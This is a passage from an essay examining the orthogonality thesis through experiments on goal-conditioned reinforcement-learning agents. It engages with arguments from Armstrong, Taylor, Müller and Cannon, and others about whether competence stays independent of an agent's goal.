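A trained goal-conditioned policy's competence depends heavily on the goal, even though it looks like a planner with a replaceable objective because its weights stay fixed while the goal changes. GOAT did far better at pushes within the right half of the table than at about equally hard pushes within the left half. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis allows competence to vary only with a goal's difficulty, which can't explain much of this gap, though the unfamiliar starting positions on the left may explain part of it.

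The argument from planners doesn't apply to this agent, whether or not we describe its policy as containing a planner. Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* distinguishes direct optimisers, which search for the best action when they need one, from amortised optimisers, which evaluate a fixed function they learned earlier. These are the ends of a spectrum, and a goal-conditioned policy is close to the amortised end. One could therefore reply that the policy contains no planner on which to test the premise, but then the first premise doesn't hold for it.

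Such agents do, however, give the thesis some support within their training range. The bit-flipping agent could aim for any of about 10¹⁵ strings with a single set of weights. If someone permanently set one of those strings as its goal, the agent would pursue it as consistently as an agent with only that goal, and as competently as it would pursue any of the others.

Whether a failure counts against the thesis also depends on its cause. Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. When the agent on the line receives the goal 5.5, it ends up at 5.72 wherever it starts, so by this test it competently pursues 5.72. The failure comes from its entangled encoding, which makes it hard to give the agent the goal we intended. A robot that ignores a new instruction and carries out the scene's original task is a similar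 case.

Missing skills are more of a problem for the second premise. The agent facing the heavy crate can't move it whatever goal it receives, so its competence doesn't extend to goals behind the crate. Some failures fit none of these descriptions. An agent may also wander about without bringing about any consistent outcome, in which case it has no goal by Armstrong's test.

### Skills and goals learned together

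Suppose an agent is in a corridor of 11 cells with a goal at the right-hand end. It has learned a value for each cell, from 1 at the goal down to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 at the far end, and it always steps to the neighbouring cell with the higher value. If the goal moves to the left-hand end, an agent with a map and a planner would only need to change its objective. The agent with learned values has to change 10 of its 11 values, and until it does, it walks away from the new goal. It has no separate objective to replace, because its skill at moving through the corridor consists of values that depend on where the goal is.

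*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) makes this point about AI systems in general. In a fully factored system, the world model, the planner and the reward function are separate parts, so developers can replace any one without affecting the others. Many reinforcement learning systems instead learn values or actions directly. According to a summary of the post, a policy that is optimal under one reward function may do very badly under another. Developers still favour such systems because they need much less computation to run, partly because they can reuse what they have learned about recurring patterns. There is therefore a trade-off between generality and efficiency, with full orthogonality at the general end.

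A goal-conditioned network avoids the corridor agent's problem for familiar goals because it learned many of them at once. For an unfamiliar goal, it has to extrapolate, and the objection to the second premise applies again. Every learned agent has practised only some goals, and it has the skills those goals required. When data and computation are limited, specialising is often the most efficient way to become more competent. Among the agents that people can feasibly train, competence therefore depends on the goal, even when the goals are equally hard. A highly trained agent may lose much of its competence if someone replaces its goal with one that needs skills it hasn't practised.

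If every possible agent failed on goals outside its training range, that would contradict the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, because a new goal would add a difficulty beyond that of the task itself. But the experiments tested only particular architectures, most of them small, and the agents couldn't learn anything further during the test, so the results don't show that every possible agent would fail.

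*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* also questions whether an agent's objective is replaceable, arguing that people can't directly program values into an AI. It uses this to argue that a vastly intelligent agent might work out that some things aren't worth doing. Limited goal ranges don't support that further step, because an arm that fails on goals in the left half of the table hasn't judged those goals to be worthless.

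### Taylor on values and beliefs

Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, argues that agents don't divide neatly into values that are independent of intelligence and beliefs that converge as intelligence increases. She expects more intelligent agents to have somewhat different values than less intelligent ones, but doesn't expect them all to have the same values. She argues mainly against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, though some of her arguments also cast doubt on the weak form.

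One of Taylor's arguments concerns limited computing power. We can choose any utility function for an ideal agent that maximises expected utility, but finding its best action is intractable in a complex world. She therefore objects that an argument from ideal agents assumes extreme intelligence from the start. Real agents need shortcuts, such as learned values and policies, and being able to choose any goal for an ideal agent doesn't guarantee the same freedom for an agent that uses shortcuts.

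She also argues that some combinations of intelligence and values are more natural than others, because a goal can reuse parts of the agent's mental machinery. Suppose a planner takes 1,000 bits to specify and a goal takes 100, but the goal can reuse 20 bits of the planner. Together they take 1,080 bits instead of 1,100. If each additional bit halves the probability of a design, this combination is about a million times as likely as one with nothing to reuse.

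Taylor largely accepts the paperclip example, but she points out that the payment changes our beliefs about what is useful, not our values. A more intelligent person would revise those beliefs, for instance about which aliens are likely to pay. She sees this as a sign that values and beliefs are hard to separate. She also suggests that apparent values in the human brain may resemble a learned Q-function, which mixes experience with preset values.

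That suggestion comes closest to the evidence from goal-conditioned agents. But her main claim is about how an agent's goals change as its intelligence increases, while the experiments measure how an agent's competence changes when someone else changes its goal. An agent could have a narrow goal range and still have perfectly stable goals.

### Foot soldiers and generals

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to an end that someone else has set. But the claim that AI could escape human control requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider the wider situation. An agent with that ability could also reflect on its goals and revise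 them, so Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect the thesis to hold for it.

They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. Chess and Go programs are superhuman, but only within the frame of their game. A chess program has no information about the rest of the world, and in their view it becomes dangerous only if it can leave that frame.

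A goal-conditioned agent never questions its goal, yet it pursues some goals far worse than others of equal difficulty. Limited goal ranges are therefore a problem for instrumental intelligence, the kind for which Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis. This doesn't contradict them, since they accept the thesis as a claim about possible agents. The experiments don't support their view of general intelligence either, because none of the agents could reflect on a goal.

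Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the standard argument survives their criticism.

### Wanting paperclips and being paid to make them

The paperclip example compares an agent that makes paperclips for money with one that makes them for their own sake. Arbital concludes that the second can be at least as good at making them as the first. Limited goal ranges don't undermine this conclusion, because an unfamiliar task would be equally unfamiliar to both agents. The example shows that competence need not depend on whether a goal is final or instrumental. But the second premise also requires that competence not depend on what the goal is.

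Armstrong applies the same comparison to agents that have no replaceable objective. He accepts that swapping the objective is trivial only for agents with a separate utility function, and that neural networks and humans generally aren't built that way. But a person with a gun to their head would do almost anything the gunman wanted, and the gun doesn't change how intelligent they are. Employees do all kinds of work for a salary. Armstrong proposes building the gunman and the victim into one system, with a simple part that measures progress towards the goal and punishes the rest of the system for failing. If the rest adapts as people do, it will eventually adopt the goal as its own.

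This proposal widens the range of final goals to everything the system can already do for instrumental reasons, but it doesn't give the system new skills. Someone who has never held a violin can't play a concerto, however strong the incentive, and an instrumental reason to push blocks on the left half of the table wouldn't enable the robot arm to do it. The proposal works much better for human-level systems, the kind Armstrong has in mind, because they could learn many new tasks once they had a reason to.

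### Retraining for each goal

Defenders of the thesis can also reply that it is about possible agents. If an arm trained on the right half of a table fails on the left, someone can train another arm on the left. Arbital states that not every architecture has to suit every goal. Refuting the weak form of the thesis would require a tractable goal that no possible agent could pursue competently. None of the goals in the experiments comes close to this, and for most of them it is easy to describe recordings that would help an agent learn the goal.

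This reply is sound, but it gives up the second premise, that one planner works for every goal. With retraining, the argument instead needs the premise that for each goal, some process produces an agent competent at it. Armstrong defends something like this by arguing that a critic must hold that, for some goal, no kind of reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could ever produce an efficient agent with that goal. The critic must also hold that a highly motivated human society would fail to produce one even with a million years to work on it. Armstrong considers these claims extraordinarily strong.

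For trained agents, though, the new premise is weaker, because no agent can practise maximising the number of paperclips in the whole future. A single attempt would take the whole future. The agent would have to train on short tasks, such as buying steel and running a factory, and then handle a far longer one. That requires horizon generalization, which the trained agents had only in part. The same problem applies to less strange goals, such as securing humanity's long-term future.

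Training also requires some way to measure success. According to Arbital, Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful systems with limited resources. One reason is that developers may be able to supervise only goals that depend directly on what the system senses. Human-friendly goals could be among those they can't supervise, so it would be bad news if the thesis failed in this way.

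### Search with a learned model

A defender could instead keep the second premise but restrict it to agents that search explicitly. Some experimental evidence supports this. In the giant ant maze, graph search often reached distant goals, while learned policies given the same recordings almost always failed.

But a learned model has a range of its own. Suppose the agent on the line plans perfectly and receives its goal exactly, but has learned its model from moves between 0 and 1:

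predicted s′ = 0.98s + a + 0.01

Between 0 and 1, the prediction is off by at most 0.01, and the agent reaches every goal there. With a goal of 5.5, the agent stops at (5.5 − 0.01)/0.98 ≈ 5.60, where the model predicts that standing still will leave it at 5.5. It misses the goal by about 0.10, which is more than the tolerance of 0.05. In the *Dueling World Models* experiment, a planner likewise failed every time because its learned encoder misplaced the goal state.

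The limits of a model still differ from those of a policy in a way that helps the thesis, because a model that is wrong about a region of the world is wrong there for every goal. If the model predicts that the agent will reach 5.5 and it reaches 5.6, the agent can correct the model, which helps with all nearby goals. An intelligent agent would have a reason to look for such errors whatever it wanted. Arbital similarly argues that a paperclip maximiser would do science because knowledge leads to more paperclips. The agents in most of the tests had no chance to find and correct such errors.

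Efficient planners also depend on learned shortcuts. With about 30 legal moves in each position, a chess game can continue in roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ ways over the next ten moves. AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program, avoids searching them all by using a network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. If its objective became losing as quickly as possible, the rules and the search procedure would still work. But the network's suggestions would mostly be bad until someone retrained it, and searching without them would be far less effective. AlphaZero's planner is therefore only partly independent of its objective.

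The Oracle argument has a similar gap. A learned value function Q(s, a, g) is a very narrow oracle that estimates how useful an action is for reaching g, and its estimates tend to become unreliable when g is outside the training range. Armstrong's Oracle answers accurately whatever goal prompts the question, so assuming that people could build one comes close to assuming the second premise. He thinks it would be strange for a system to predict well for one goal and lose that ability when its goals change, but goal-conditioned agents regularly show a milder version of this loss.

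### Structure that widens the range

Attention, bilinear transduction and symmetry have each extended the range of goals an agent can handle. If this continued, an agent's dependence on its training goals might eventually become too small to matter.

Each of these methods assumes something about how the right action changes with the goal, and it helps only with goals for which that assumption holds. Rotating a push, for instance, can't make it longer. The results so far show that these methods widen the range of goals an agent can handle, within new limits, but not that they enable it to handle any goal.

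How much this matters depends on the standard. Under Yudkowsky's 95% standard, a small remaining loss on unfamiliar goals would be acceptable, while Christiano's standard requires the loss to disappear as systems improve. The robot experiments can't show whether either standard is met, because they measure one agent's success rates on several goals, whereas both standards compare different agents, each with its own goal and the design that suits it best.

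### Possible, swappable and arbitrary goals

People use the word "orthogonality" for at least three claims, each of which needs separate evidence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises the name because many readers take it to mean that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, a much stronger claim than that any combination of the two is possible. It finds the same ambiguity in Armstrong's paper. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, where developers can build an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a finished agent can switch between arbitrary goals.

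- **Possible:** for almost any final goal, a highly competent agent with that goal could exist.
- **Swappable:** someone can replace an existing agent's goal without retraining it, and the agent stays equally competent.
- **Arbitrary:** training tends to produce goals that have little to do with how competent the agent is.

Limited goal ranges don't refute the first claim, although they weaken one argument for it. Bostrom and Armstrong mainly defend this claim, and retraining is a legitimate way to satisfy it. The claim may be too weak to be very useful in practice. In Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a commenter worries that the space of possible minds is so broad that orthogonality distracts from the minds we should be interested in.

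The experiments bear most on the second claim. At least if the claim allows any goal in the slot, it is false for the goal-conditioned agents that failed on new goals. A weaker version, restricted to goals that need familiar skills, fits the evidence much better. Even this version requires the goal to be encoded in a form the policy can use, and an entangled encoding may not be usable.

The variety of instructions that the language-model agents of 2026 accept probably doesn't show that their final goals are swappable. These agents accept any goal that a user can put into words, and one set of weights can attempt an enormous variety of tasks, but an agent can accept an instruction without being competent to carry it out, and an instruction is probably not a final goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) explains final goals as those to which an agent tailors everything else it does, and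 Bostrom's replies to critics rely on the possibility that such goals are stable and overriding. An instruction typically lasts for one task and can be overridden by a later instruction or the developer's rules, so it is more like an order to Müller and Cannon's foot soldier. If the agent has a final goal at all, it may be something like following instructions, or something else that training instilled, and a new instruction doesn't change it. Handling many instructions well is therefore evidence of a wide range of skills. To test whether a model's final goals are swappable, researchers would have to change what it pursues across all instructions and then check whether its skills survive.

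Experiments on goal ranges provide very little evidence about the third claim, because the experimenters supplied the goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) rejects this claim while accepting that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. It argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, selection favours goals that involve gaining intelligence, keeping options open and expanding the agent's model of the world. Testing that argument would require observing which goals emerge and persist under competition.

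A limited goal range also gives little assurance that a capable agent will be safe. In a comment on Taylor's essay, Wei Dai points out that alignment remains as important as ever if superintelligent systems can end up with different values, only some of which match ours. Pursuing a harmful goal often takes no unusual skills. For example, an agent that has learned to raise money for a hospital already has most of the skills needed to raise money for a fraud.
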